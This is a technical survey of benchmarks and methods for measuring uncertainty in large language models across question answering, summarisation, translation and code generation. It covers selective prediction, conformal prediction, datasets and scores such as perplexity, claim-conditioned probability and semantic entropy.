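# Benchmarks for the reliability of large language models in question answering, summarisation, translation and code generation

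## What a reliability benchmark measures

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. People use such models to answer questions, summarise documents, translate and write code. The models make mistakes in all four tasks, and the mistakes often read as fluently as correct output. Researchers in uncertainty quantification have proposed dozens of ways to compute an uncertainty score for each output, a number that should be higher when the output is more likely to be bad. A reliability benchmark tests these methods by combining public datasets with a rule for grading outputs, so that anyone can check whether bad outputs get higher scores.

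### How a language model produces text

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For each text, it computes a number called a logit for every token that might come next. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1, by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with the prompt "So long and thanks for" and a four-word vocabulary. The logits 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 become probabilities of 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until it picks a special token that marks the end.

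Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, which is "all" here. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so "the" comes up about one time in three. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The software divides every logit by the temperature before applying softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "all" rises to 0.59, and at 0.1 it reaches 0.95. At 10, the four words are nearly level, between 0.23 and 0.27. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding, so practitioners also call greedy decoding "temperature 0".

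The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it. If "all" has a probability of 0.44 and "the" has a probability of 0.77 after it, the probability of the pair is about 0.34. Many uncertainty scores start from this product. Others start from repeated sampling, since a model that gives five different answers to the same question is presumably less certain than one that gives the same answer five times. Huang, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Look Before You Leap*, sampled five outputs per prompt at a temperature of 0.7 to measure uncertainty this way.

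At temperature 0 the same prompt should in theory always produce the same text, but on commercial servers it often does not. The AI company Thinking Machines traced this to batch size in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. A server processes requests in batches, and the size of the batch changes the order in which numbers are added. Because computers round off when they add, the order affects the last digits of the result. The text that one user receives can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server, and a benchmark run on a hosted model may not repeat exactly.

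### Accuracy and reliability

In these benchmarks, reliability is whether one can tell which of a model's outputs are wrong. This differs from accuracy, which is how often the model is right.

Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 80 right, so they rank equally on accuracy. The first model's 20 wrong answers have its 20 highest uncertainty scores, while the second model's scores are unrelated to its errors. If the 20 most uncertain answers from each model are withheld, the first is left with 80 answers, all correct. The second loses, on average, 4 wrong answers and 16 right ones, which leaves 64 correct out of 80, so its accuracy is still 80%.

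Real confidence scores fall between these extremes, and two scores for the same model can differ considerably. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tested several scores for Qwen-7B on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. One score was based on the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, and another on asking the model to verify its own answer. Among the 80% of answers with the highest confidence, 36.9% were wrong under the first score and 27.1% under the second. When the error rate was capped at 10%, the model could answer fewer than 1% of the questions using the first score and 46% using the second. Self-verification had a smaller advantage on TruthfulQA, a dataset of questions that invite common misconceptions. At the same 80% cut-off, its error rate was 39.5%, compared with 44.4% for the average log-probability and 37.5% for a score based on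 summed log-probabilities. A reliability result therefore applies to a particular combination of model, score and dataset, and is weak evidence about other combinations.

Researchers in this field use the terms "uncertainty" and "confidence" loosely. In *Generating with Confidence*, Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023) use "uncertainty" for the spread of possible answers to a prompt and "confidence" for the trust that a particular answer deserves. They found that confidence predicts better than uncertainty whether a given answer is correct. Most benchmarks accept either measure as long as each output has a score, and the term "uncertainty score" covers both. In this usage, a confidence score is an uncertainty score reversed so that higher is better, and scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

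### The loop that every benchmark runs

For each prompt in a dataset, the software has the model generate an output. A grader, which may be a rule, a metric, another model or a suite of tests, grades the output's quality. The method being tested computes an uncertainty score for the same output without access to the grade. The benchmark measures how well the uncertainty scores predict the grades across the dataset.

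A reliability benchmark must keep its grades separate from its uncertainty scores. The grader usually has a reference, which is the human-written answer, summary or translation that comes with the dataset. An uncertainty method must work without the reference, because the correct answer isn't available when someone asks a model a real question. Huang and colleagues define an uncertainty score as a function of only the model, the prompt, the output and the token probabilities.

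The study tested twelve uncertainty methods with eight general-purpose models on question answering, summarisation and translation, and with seven programming models on code generation. For text, the grade was how close the output was in meaning to the reference, as measured by a separate language model. For code, half of the grade depended on whether the program ran and half on the share of test cases it passed. The grades were then correlated with the uncertainty scores for each pairing of model and dataset.

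Either a poor method or a poor grader can cause a weak correlation in such a table. If a grader marks a correct answer as wrong because of its wording, the benchmark penalises a method for rightly giving that answer a low uncertainty score.

An uncertainty score can do well in this loop without being a probability. A score of 3.7 means nothing by itself, but it is useful if outputs with that score tend to be worse than outputs with a score of 2. Benchmarks separately measure whether answers given with 90% confidence are correct 90% of the time.

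### Selective prediction

A score that orders outputs well is mainly used for selective prediction, in which the system answers when uncertainty is low and passes the other cases on. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to a 1970 paper by Chow, who derived the best rule for a classifier that can decline to decide, given the penalties for making an error and for declining.

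The modern version has two parts, a predictor *f* that produces an answer and a selector *g* that outputs 1 for "answer" and 0 for "abstain". In practice the selector is a threshold on the uncertainty score. Two quantities describe how the system behaves, in the notation of *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026):

- coverage, P(*g*(*x*) = 1), the share of prompts that the system answers;
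- selective risk, E[ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*) | *g*(*x*) = 1], the average loss ℓ on those prompts. If a wrong answer costs 1 and a right answer costs 0, this is the error rate among the answers given.

A stricter threshold lowers coverage and, if the score is informative, also lowers risk. At 80% coverage, the two imaginary models above have selective risks of 0% and 20%.

Depending on the setting, rejected cases may go to a human expert or a stronger model, or may prompt the operator to collect more data (*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, 2025). *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2024) gives healthcare as an example of a field where errors are harmful enough to justify the extra work. The right threshold depends on the harm from errors and the work of handling rejected cases. A benchmark cannot determine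 that threshold, so benchmarks usually evaluate a score over a range of thresholds.

Developers can also train a model to decline by itself, without a separate score. Such a model has a fixed coverage, whereas a score lets users change the coverage by moving a threshold. To compare the two fairly, *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) sets the threshold so that both approaches answer the same share of questions, then compares their error rates.

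### White-box and black-box access

A method can only use what the model's owner makes available. White-box methods need token probabilities or the model's internal states. Black-box methods need only the text, so they work with any model a user can prompt. Lin and colleagues developed black-box methods because many models are available only through a company's interface, and many of those with public weights are too large for most people to run.

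The line between white-box and black-box access is not sharp. When Huang and colleagues tested GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, OpenAI's interface returned only the probabilities of the five most likely tokens at each step. They call this a grey-box setting. It allowed some token-probability methods but ruled out any that depend on the model's inner layers.

Black-box methods often need more computation. A score based on token probabilities takes almost no computation beyond generating the output. A method that compares ten sampled answers has to generate all ten, and then usually runs a second model to decide which of them mean the same thing. Asking the model to state its confidence in words is a black-box method that needs less computation than sampling.

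### Missing knowledge and ambiguous tasks

Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in a model's knowledge, and more training data or a better model would reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the task itself. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a fair coin toss, which no amount of training lets a model predict with better than even odds. Lin and colleagues give the example of when the Philadelphia Eagles last won the Super Bowl, a question that had two defensible answers in 2023 because the team won the 2017 season's final in February 2018.

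The distinction matters to a benchmark because most uncertainty scores respond to both kinds, while the grade is supposed to reflect only errors. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, set this out in mathematical form. Let *p\** be the true distribution over correct answers and *p* the model's distribution. Then

total uncertainty = H(*p\**) + KL(*p\** ‖ *p*).

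The first term, the entropy of the true answers, measures aleatoric uncertainty and is zero when only one answer is right. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures epistemic uncertainty as the distance of the model's distribution from the true one.

One question used by Tomov and colleagues asks for the name of one princess in the film *Frozen*. From counts in a text collection, they estimate a true distribution of 0.67 for Elsa and 0.33 for Anna. A model with exactly these probabilities has no epistemic uncertainty, yet its answers will vary from one sample to the next, with an entropy of about 0.63. If a question has only one right answer, and a model assigns 0.67 to that answer and 0.33 to a wrong one, the entropy is again 0.63, but the epistemic uncertainty is −ln 0.67, or about 0.40. Tomov and colleagues prove that no score computed from the model's probabilities alone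 can tell the two cases apart.

They also explain why such scores do well on ordinary benchmarks. When a question has only one right answer, a model that spreads its probability over many answers cannot have put much on the right one, so high disagreement guarantees high epistemic uncertainty. If the model is good on average, low disagreement implies that it is probably right, but it may also have settled on a wrong answer. *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argues more broadly that most current methods measure whether a model is consistent with itself and so miss errors that it repeats with confidence, which users would particularly want to catch.

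Tomov and colleagues found that existing methods fell to nearly random performance on questions with several right answers. Standard datasets also contain such questions. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) reports that about 16% of questions are ambiguous in TriviaQA, a widely used trivia dataset that was not designed to be ambiguous. Across six uncertainty methods, scores predicted errors better on the unambiguous questions.

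The sensible response to uncertainty also depends on its source. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, wrote 539 sets of three related questions. One question in each set has a single answer, so uncertainty suggests missing knowledge, and the system should abstain or look the answer up. Another, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War", has several acceptable answers, and the system should pick one. The third leaves out a necessary detail, and the system should ask for it. The three models tested rarely asked, and instead chose an interpretation and answered as if nothing were missing. Uncertainty scores tracked answer quality best on the questions with a single answer.

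Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, call the two-way split too crude for language models and distinguish four sources of uncertainty instead: the input, the model's parameters, the token probabilities and the decoding process. For instance, a higher temperature makes outputs vary more even when the question and the model stay the same. Lin and colleagues, by contrast, argue that separating the sources is difficult and that practical applications typically do not require it. They say total uncertainty should still rank outputs properly if the prompts are about equally open-ended, which is a fair assumption within a set of factual questions but not across different kinds of task.

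### Why the four tasks differ

Short factual questions are the easiest to score because the correct answer can often be written in only a few ways. If a question asks which hormone people with type 1 diabetes lack, for example, there are few ways to write the answer other than "insulin". But "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" mean the same thing, and a score that treats them as disagreement will overstate the uncertainty. Lin and colleagues chose question answering for their experiments because it is easy to evaluate, whereas open-ended text would have required expensive human judgement.

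A text can be summarised well in many ways, because writers differ in what they select and how they phrase it. A low probability for any one summary is therefore weak evidence about its quality, and a single reference covers only a small part of what a grader should accept. Length adds another difficulty, because a method has to condense hundreds of token probabilities into one number, and one false sentence among ten true ones may be missed. Good translations vary less because the source text fixes the meaning, but their wording can still differ.

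Programs vary as much as prose does, and two correct solutions to the same problem may not share a line. But programs can be run, so a test suite can accept both solutions without comparing either to a reference. The grade then depends on how the programs behave in the cases tested. An uncertainty method that compares the text of several sampled programs without running them may count two working solutions as a disagreement.

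## The cross-task studies and the public datasets they use

Several research groups have tested the same uncertainty methods on more than one kind of task. Huang and colleagues cover question answering, summarisation, translation and code generation in a study that first appeared in 2023 and now includes newer models such as GPT-4o. Vashurin and colleagues leave out code but add a test in which models write biographies and each method scores the individual factual claims. The June 2026 study by Ou and colleagues covers trivia questions, school mathematics and code, but not summarisation or translation.

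*Benchmarking LLMs via Uncertainty Quantification* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses one main method to compare models, whereas the previous three studies compare methods. Its five tasks are question answering, reading comprehension, commonsense inference, choosing a reply in a dialogue, and summarisation, all rewritten as multiple-choice questions.

*Instance-level Performance Prediction for Long-form Generation Tasks* (Hsu, Braylan and colleagues, 2025) also covers all four tasks, but its benchmark requires a method to predict each output's grade, such as 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, rather than only rank the outputs. The method must also give an interval that should contain the true grade 95% of the time. To get these predictions from ordinary uncertainty scores, Hsu and colleagues train a small regression model on outputs with known grades.

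The groups chose their methods by different criteria. Huang and colleagues wanted methods that work on commercial models, so their twelve methods need at most token probabilities. Four use those probabilities directly, two compare sampled outputs, and six replace one token of an output with likely alternatives and measure how much the rest changes. Vashurin and colleagues implemented nearly thirty methods, including some that need the model's internal states or examples of training data. Ou and colleagues chose 21 methods with open or reproducible code, and Hsu and colleagues used seven black-box methods. The best method in one study may therefore not have been tested in another.

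### The datasets

The question-answering datasets vary more than those for the other tasks. TriviaQA holds trivia questions with very short answers. In CoQA, each question belongs to a conversation about a passage, and the model sees the earlier questions. MMLU contains four-option exam questions in 57 subjects, and GSM8K contains school mathematics problems. Huang and colleagues chose two datasets with longer answers, ELI5-Category and WikiQA. ELI5-Category comes from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and WikiQA pairs questions typed into the search engine Bing with text from Wikipedia. After removing duplicates and questions without answers, they had only 243 WikiQA questions left.

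For summarisation, CNN/Daily Mail pairs news articles with highlights written by the articles' authors, and XSum pairs BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. The main translation sets come from WMT, a yearly evaluation of translation systems. For code generation, HumanEval gives a model the opening of a Python function and a description of what it should do, and MBPP contains entry-level Python problems written by crowd workers.

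The table below lists the main datasets. Vashurin and colleagues computed the average lengths, in tokens, from the reference outputs. Among the graders, ROUGE-L and CodeBLEU measure overlap with the reference text or program. Embedding similarity turns two texts into vectors and compares their directions. AlignScore uses a model to estimate whether one text supports another, and COMET is a model that predicts human ratings of translations.

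| Task | Dataset | Test size | Output length | Grader | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | TriviaQA | 17,210 | 4 tokens | AlignScore; right or wrong | Vashurin and colleagues; Ou and colleagues |
| Question answering | CoQA | 500 conversations | 4 tokens | AlignScore | Vashurin and colleagues |
| Question answering | MMLU | 14,042 | 3 tokens | Accuracy | Vashurin and colleagues; Ye and colleagues |
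| Question answering | GSM8K | 1,319 | 129 tokens with working | Accuracy | Vashurin and colleagues; Ou and colleagues |
| Question answering | ELI5-Category | 5,411 | A paragraph | Embedding similarity | Huang and colleagues |
| Question answering | WikiQA | 243 | A sentence | Embedding similarity | Huang and colleagues |
| Summarisation | CNN/Daily Mail | 11,490 | A few sentences | Embedding similarity | Huang and colleagues |
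| Summarisation | XSum | 11,334 | 30 tokens | ROUGE-L, AlignScore | Vashurin and colleagues |
| Summarisation | HaluSum | 10,000, half for calibration | One letter | Accuracy | Ye and colleagues |
| Summarisation | SummEval | 937 outputs | A few sentences | Language model as judge, text similarity | Hsu and colleagues |
| Translation | WMT14 French–English | 3,003 | 33 tokens | Embedding similarity; COMET and AlignScore | Huang and colleagues; Vashurin and colleagues |
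| Translation | WMT19 German–English | 2,998 | 34 tokens | COMET, AlignScore | Vashurin and colleagues |
| Translation | Opus-100 English–Spanish | 1,194 outputs | A sentence | Language model as judge, text similarity | Hsu and colleagues |
| Code | HumanEval | 164 | One function | Running the code, tests | Huang and colleagues; Ou and colleagues |
| Code | MBPP | 500 | A short program | Running the code, tests | Huang and colleagues |
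| Code | BigCodeBench | 665 outputs | A program | Language model as judge, CodeBLEU | Hsu and colleagues |

Output length varies as much within question answering as between tasks. A GSM8K reference solution is about four times as long as an XSum summary because it includes the working, while an MMLU answer is three tokens long. Vashurin and colleagues therefore combine the shortest and longest outputs in their benchmark when they average over question answering.

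The same dataset can also be used for different tasks. Ou and colleagues run each of their datasets in two settings. In the answer-only setting, which they use for 16 of their methods, the model must answer directly. In the other, it writes out its reasoning first. GSM8K problems are much harder without written reasoning, so a GSM8K result means little unless the reader knows which setting was used.

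Hsu and colleagues grade programs without running them. They measure each program's overlap with a reference program and use a second language model, which is also given the reference, to rate the program's correctness. On BigCodeBench, the average grade was 0.11 for overlap and 0.77 for rated correctness, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The two scales are not necessarily comparable, but a method that predicts one grade well may not predict the other, or whether the program works.

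### Samples, prompts and models

Few of the studies use their datasets in full. Vashurin and colleagues capped each at 2,000 test items, except for MMLU, where they took up to 100 questions per subject. They set aside another 1,000 training items for the methods that have to be fitted to examples. Huang and colleagues ran open models on whole datasets but used samples for the commercial ones, because a single call could take 20 seconds. They estimated that one commercial model would need nearly 575 hours to process CNN/Daily Mail. Their samples consisted of 100 items from each text dataset, 40 problems from HumanEval and 125 from MBPP.

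Samples of this size limit what the results can show. A correlation near zero has a 95% margin of error of about ±0.2 with 100 items and ±0.3 with 40. Many differences between methods on the commercial models are smaller than these margins.

HumanEval is small even when a study uses all 164 problems. Ou and colleagues give error ranges for AUROC, the chance that a wrong output has a higher uncertainty score than a right one. For Qwen3-1.7B, the range is typically below ±1 percentage point on TriviaQA and above ±4 on HumanEval. Estimates on GSM8K are about as imprecise in the answer-only setting, despite its 1,319 problems, because the model gave hardly any right answers to compare with the wrong ones.

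Prompts differ as well. For TriviaQA, MMLU and GSM8K, Vashurin and colleagues put five solved examples before each question. For XSum and translation, they give only the instruction and the text. They also cap each output at a length that covers 99% of the training references. Huang and colleagues add "TL;DR" after a news article to prompt a summary, and show one example translation before each sentence to translate. Some of their models ignored the "TL;DR" cue and continued the article. Replacing a token barely changed these continuations, so the token-replacement methods gave low uncertainty scores to outputs that were not summaries.

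Most of the models in these studies are small. For the text tasks, Huang and colleagues use four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama 2, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Phi-3) and four OpenAI models, ranging from GPT-3 to GPT-4o. For code, they use seven models, including Code Llama, StarCoder 2, DeepSeek Coder and CodeQwen1.5. Vashurin and colleagues mainly test the base versions of Mistral 7B and Stable LM 2 12B, which were not trained to follow instructions. For black-box question answering, they switch to the instruction-trained versions and add GPT-4o mini. Ou and colleagues use Qwen3 with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, Llama 3.2 with 1 and 3 billion, and the much larger DeepSeek-V3 through its public interface.

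Model size probably affects which kinds of method do better. Self-assessment methods rely on the model's ability to judge its own answers, and Vashurin and colleagues suggest that their two base models may be too small for that. A poor result for self-assessment in these studies is therefore weak evidence about larger models.

### Multiple choice and conformal prediction

Ye and colleagues give two reasons for using multiple choice. Most leaderboards and benchmark datasets already use it, and the randomness of text generation makes uncertainty in free text hard to measure in a reproducible way. The format also suits their main method, conformal prediction, a statistical technique that returns a set of answers instead of one answer with a score. The user picks an error rate α, and the set *C*(*X*) for a question *X* must contain the right answer *Y* with a guaranteed probability:

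P(*Y* ∈ *C*(*X*)) ≥ 1 − α.

They set α to 0.1, so the sets should contain the right answer at least 90% of the time. They use the size of each set as the uncertainty score.

The method needs a calibration set of *n* questions with known answers. The model assigns a probability to each option, and each calibration question gets a score of 1 minus the probability of the right option. The software sorts the scores and takes the one in position ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as a threshold, where the brackets mean rounding up. For a new question, the set includes every option whose probability is at least 1 minus the threshold.

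With 99 calibration questions, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. Suppose it is 0.85. The set then includes every option with a probability of at least 0.15. If the model gives six options probabilities of 0.60, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, the set contains the first two. If it gives one option 0.93, the set contains only that option.

The guarantee follows from a counting argument. If the new question comes from the same distribution as the 99 others, the score of its right answer is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among all the scores, so it is at or below the threshold at least 90% of the time. This holds even for a poor model, which produces larger sets. But the calibration questions must resemble the new ones, a condition that *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering* (2023) also states. That earlier study left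 free-form text to future work.

The 90% is also an average over questions. The rule above, LAC, tends to leave out the right answer too often on hard questions and include it more often than necessary on easy ones. A second rule, APS, addresses this by adding up the probabilities from the most likely option down to the right one, but it produces larger sets on average. In the example, if the second option is right, its APS score is 0.60 + 0.20 = 0.80. Ye and colleagues report results averaged over the two rules and three prompt wordings.

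Each of the study's five datasets has 10,000 questions, half for calibration and half for testing. The summarisation questions come from HaluSum, which builds on CNN/Daily Mail and has two candidate summaries per article. Two candidates from other questions, plus "I don't know" and "None of the above", bring the number of options to six.

This conversion removes the need to sample, because the model's probabilities cover every permitted answer, and grading only requires checking a letter. The sets also behaved as the theory predicts. The lowest coverage for any model on any task was 89.56%, and every model averaged above 90% over the five tasks. Errors were also more common when the sets were larger. On MMLU, InternLM-7B was right 80% of the time when the LAC set had one option and 13% of the time when it had six.

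However, the model picks a summary from a list instead of writing one, and can often rule out the two borrowed candidates because they concern a different article. The test therefore leaves out the hard parts of scoring a summary, such as its length and the many acceptable ways to phrase it. HaluSum results are evidence about whether models recognise a good summary, but they provide little evidence about uncertainty scores for summaries that models write themselves.

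The guarantee does not hold for free text either. Ye and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each TriviaQA question and built sets from them. Coverage fell to between 77% and 89%, depending on the model, because sometimes none of the 20 answers was right.

Comparing models by set size also needs care. One of the study's main conclusions is that a more accurate model can be less certain. On the dialogue task, InternLM-7B was right 44% of the time and MPT-7B 24%, yet their sets averaged 3.63 and 3.59 options. That gap is tiny, and blind guessing among four options needs an average of 3.6 to reach 90% coverage, so neither model's sets were meaningfully smaller than a guesser's.

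### How far the studies overlap

No two of these five studies use the same set of datasets, and studies that share a dataset often grade the outputs differently. For French–English translation from WMT14, Huang and colleagues grade translations by embedding similarity, while Vashurin and colleagues use COMET and AlignScore. On HumanEval, Huang and colleagues give a program that fails every test a grade of 0.5 if it runs, whereas Ou and colleagues need each program to be marked right or wrong.

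The three studies have almost no models in common. GPT-4o mini is the only model that both Huang and colleagues and Vashurin and colleagues tested, and Vashurin and colleagues ran it only on question-answering datasets that Huang and colleagues did not use. Ou and colleagues share no model with either. Because no two studies tested the same model on the same dataset, no result in one directly confirms or contradicts a result in another. Readers can compare only broader patterns, such as whether sampling-based methods tend to do well on short answers.

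More recent work has moved partway towards a common collection of datasets. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026), which tests models that do not generate text in the usual way, one token at a time, uses all seven datasets in the table from Vashurin and colleagues and adds SamSum, a set of chat conversations with summaries. Other papers still choose their own mix. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses question answering, GSM8K, XSum and German–English translation from WMT16. *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (2026) uses TriviaQA, CNN/Daily Mail, WMT19 and MAQA, a dataset of questions with several right answers.

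These three papers cover question answering, summarisation and translation but not code generation. Only two of the studies described here, one by Huang and colleagues and one by Hsu and colleagues, include all four tasks, and Hsu and colleagues did not run the programs their model generated.

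## The uncertainty methods under comparison

Most of the dozens of uncertainty methods in these studies are variations on a few calculations. Some use the probabilities of the tokens in one output, and others compare several outputs to the same prompt. The rest replace a token to see what changes, measure how far a text is from the training data, or ask the model how sure it is.

The same families have different names in different papers. The table sets the names used in three comparisons beside the ones used here.

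| Family | Vashurin and colleagues | Huang and colleagues | Ou and colleagues | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token-probability | Information-based | Single-inference | Single-pass | Token probabilities |
| Sampling-based | Sample diversity | Sample-based | Consensus-based | Text; token probabilities for some methods |
| Token perturbation | No separate family | Perturbation-based | No separate family | Token probabilities, and a way to continue from an altered output |
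| Density-based | Density-based | Left out | Single-pass | Internal states and training examples |
| Self-assessment | Reflexive | Left out | Single-pass | Text; token probabilities for one version of P(True) |

Huang and colleagues group their sample-based and perturbation-based methods as "multi-inference", and Goloburda and colleagues call sampling-based methods "consistency-based". Ou and colleagues also list Bayesian and ensemble methods, which measure how much predictions change when the model's weights change. A deep ensemble, for example, consists of several models trained from different starting points. This takes a lot of computation with large language models, and the other two studies leave out Bayesian and ensemble methods.

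*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) classifies methods by where in the model's computation they measure uncertainty: in the updates made by individual components, the hidden states (the vectors passed between layers), the token probabilities, or the meanings of the outputs. For example, density-based methods use hidden states, and sequence probability uses token probabilities.

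### Sequence probability and length

The simplest score is 1 minus the probability of the whole output. For a prompt *x* and an output *y* whose *n* tokens have probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ,

*U* = 1 − P(*y* | *x*) = 1 − *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ.

Vashurin and colleagues call this maximum sequence probability, or MSP. Other papers use the negative log-likelihood, −ln P(*y* | *x*), which ranks outputs in the same order. Both need token probabilities but almost no extra computation.

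The main weakness of multiplying token probabilities is that every extra token lowers the product. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a 4-token answer, roughly the length of a reference answer in TriviaQA, has a probability of 0.66. A 128-token answer, roughly the length of one in GSM8K, has a probability of about 0.0000014. The longer answer looks almost impossible even though each of its tokens is just as probable. Programs have the same problem, which *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) handles either by adjusting for length or by treating all sampled programs as equally likely.

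The usual adjustment, length normalisation, averages the log-probabilities instead of adding them. Perplexity is the exponential of the negative average:

perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*).

Both answers above now score 1/0.9, or 1.11. Perplexity needs the same access as sequence probability and costs no more.

However, averaging can hide a single doubtful token. Suppose one token, perhaps a date, has a probability of 0.05 and all the others have 0.99. The perplexity is 2.13 for a 4-token answer but only 1.17 for a 20-token answer, which is close to the 1.01 of an answer with no doubtful token. Later tokens also tend to be easy to predict from earlier ones. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of the label "Business & Finance", where the last word may be nearly certain once the model has written "Business &". The average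 then understates any doubt about the first word.

Huang and colleagues also test a score equal to the largest value of −ln *p*ᵢ, which depends only on the least probable token. A longer answer therefore doesn't dilute the effect of the doubtful date, but one unusual, harmless word can determine the whole score.

Normalisation also removes any real connection between length and errors. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, point out that dividing by length amounts to assuming that longer outputs are no more uncertain than shorter ones. This assumption often fails in mathematics, where harder problems tend to need longer solutions. On three sets of mathematics problems, *TokUR* (2025) found that normalising the log-likelihood lowered its AUROC, and that output length alone was a competitive uncertainty score.

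Averaging does not fully remove the effect of length either. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, fitted straight lines to uncertainty scores against length for Llama 3.1 8B on translation, summarisation and mathematics. Uncertainty based on sequence probability rose with length, as expected, but perplexity fell. Translation quality barely changed with length, so the trend in perplexity on that task was a flaw in the score.

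The correction fits a line *û* = *α* × length + *β* to the scores *u* of a set of outputs and uses *u* − *û* as the new score. An output then counts as uncertain only if its score is high for its length. For mathematics and summarisation, where quality varies with length, the correction also fits a line *q̂* that predicts quality from length, and the new score is *u* − *û* − *q̂*. Fitting *q̂* requires graded outputs, while the version without it needs no reference answers.

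### Token entropy and claim-conditioned probability

Sequence probability depends only on the tokens the model chose. Mean token entropy also takes account of the alternatives. At each position, the software computes the entropy of the distribution over the whole vocabulary,

H = −Σ *p* ln *p*,

and then averages over positions. In the "So long and thanks for" example, the four probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08 have an entropy of 1.21, close to the maximum of ln 4, or 1.39. A distribution with 0.97 on one word and 0.01 on each of the others has an entropy of 0.17.

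Entropy takes little compute to calculate, but an interface that returns only the five most likely tokens gives an incomplete distribution. Entropy also rises whenever several words would fit equally well, even if the choice doesn't affect the meaning. Because it is averaged over positions, it can hide a single doubtful token, as perplexity can.

Claim-conditioned probability (CCP) tries to count only the alternatives that would change what a text claims. At each position, the software substitutes the most likely alternative tokens one at a time. An NLI model then judges whether each altered text entails the original, contradicts it, or does neither. The score for token *i* is

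CCPᵢ = (total probability of entailing alternatives) / (total probability of entailing and contradicting alternatives),

and the uncertainty of the text is 1 − CCP₁ × CCP₂ × … × CCPₙ.

Suppose a model writes "Einstein was born in Ulm", with probabilities of 0.6 for "Ulm", 0.2 for "Munich" and 0.2 for "1879" as the last word. CCP counts "Munich", which contradicts the original, but excludes "1879", which gives a year instead of a place. The original word counts as entailing itself, so CCP for this position is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. Sequence probability would use 0.6, which is lower because it includes the model's uncertainty about whether to give a place or a year.

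CCP needs token probabilities and an NLI model, but no further outputs from the language model. It can score a whole output or one factual claim within it. Mistakes by the NLI model directly affect the score. Uncertainty can still accumulate in a long text because CCP multiplies across tokens.

Vashurin and colleagues include several less common scores in this family. Pointwise mutual information compares each token's probability with and without the prompt, which requires a second pass through the model. A conditional version makes this comparison only at positions where the entropy is above a threshold. Rényi divergence and Fisher–Rao distance measure how far each token distribution is from one that gives every token the same probability. Both grow as the model becomes more certain, so they must be negated to serve as uncertainty scores.

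### Measuring disagreement between samples

Suppose a model is asked where Einstein was born, and its five sampled answers are "Ulm", "In Ulm", "He was born in Ulm", "Munich" and "Bavaria". All five strings are different, but the first three mean the same thing, so grouping the answers by meaning gives clusters of 3, 1 and 1.

The variation ratio, or VR, is 1 minus the average similarity between pairs of samples. If similarity is 1 within a cluster and 0 between clusters, three of the ten pairs match, so VR is 1 − 3/10 = 0.70. A related score, VRO, describes a particular answer rather than the prompt, because it compares the samples with the original output that the user would see. If that output is "Ulm", three of the five samples match it and VRO is 0.40. If it is "Munich", only one matches and VRO is 0.80.

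Similarity usually falls between 0 and 1. Huang and colleagues measured it with word-overlap metrics suited to each task, such as BLEU for translation, and with the cosine similarity between text embeddings. Embeddings did better on the text tasks, raising the sample-based methods' correlation with output quality by an average of 0.137.

Lexical similarity is the average word overlap between samples, usually measured by ROUGE-L or BLEU. Low overlap means high uncertainty. The method works with text alone and needs no second model. But ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, gives "Ulm" and "He was born in Ulm" a similarity of only 0.33, while "He was born in Ulm" and "He was born in Munich" score 0.80 although the two contradict each other.

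### Semantic entropy

Entropy can also measure the spread of the samples. Each of the five strings makes up one fifth of the samples, so the entropy over strings is ln 5 = 1.61. Five different cities would give the same value. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced, groups the answers by meaning first. The clusters make up 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 of the samples, so the entropy over meanings is

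−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.95.

To form the clusters, an NLI model compares pairs of answers, and two answers go in the same cluster if each entails the other. The software attaches the question to both answers first, because an answer such as "Ulm" is not a statement on its own and entails nothing. Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 outputs by hand and found that the model's judgements were right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA.

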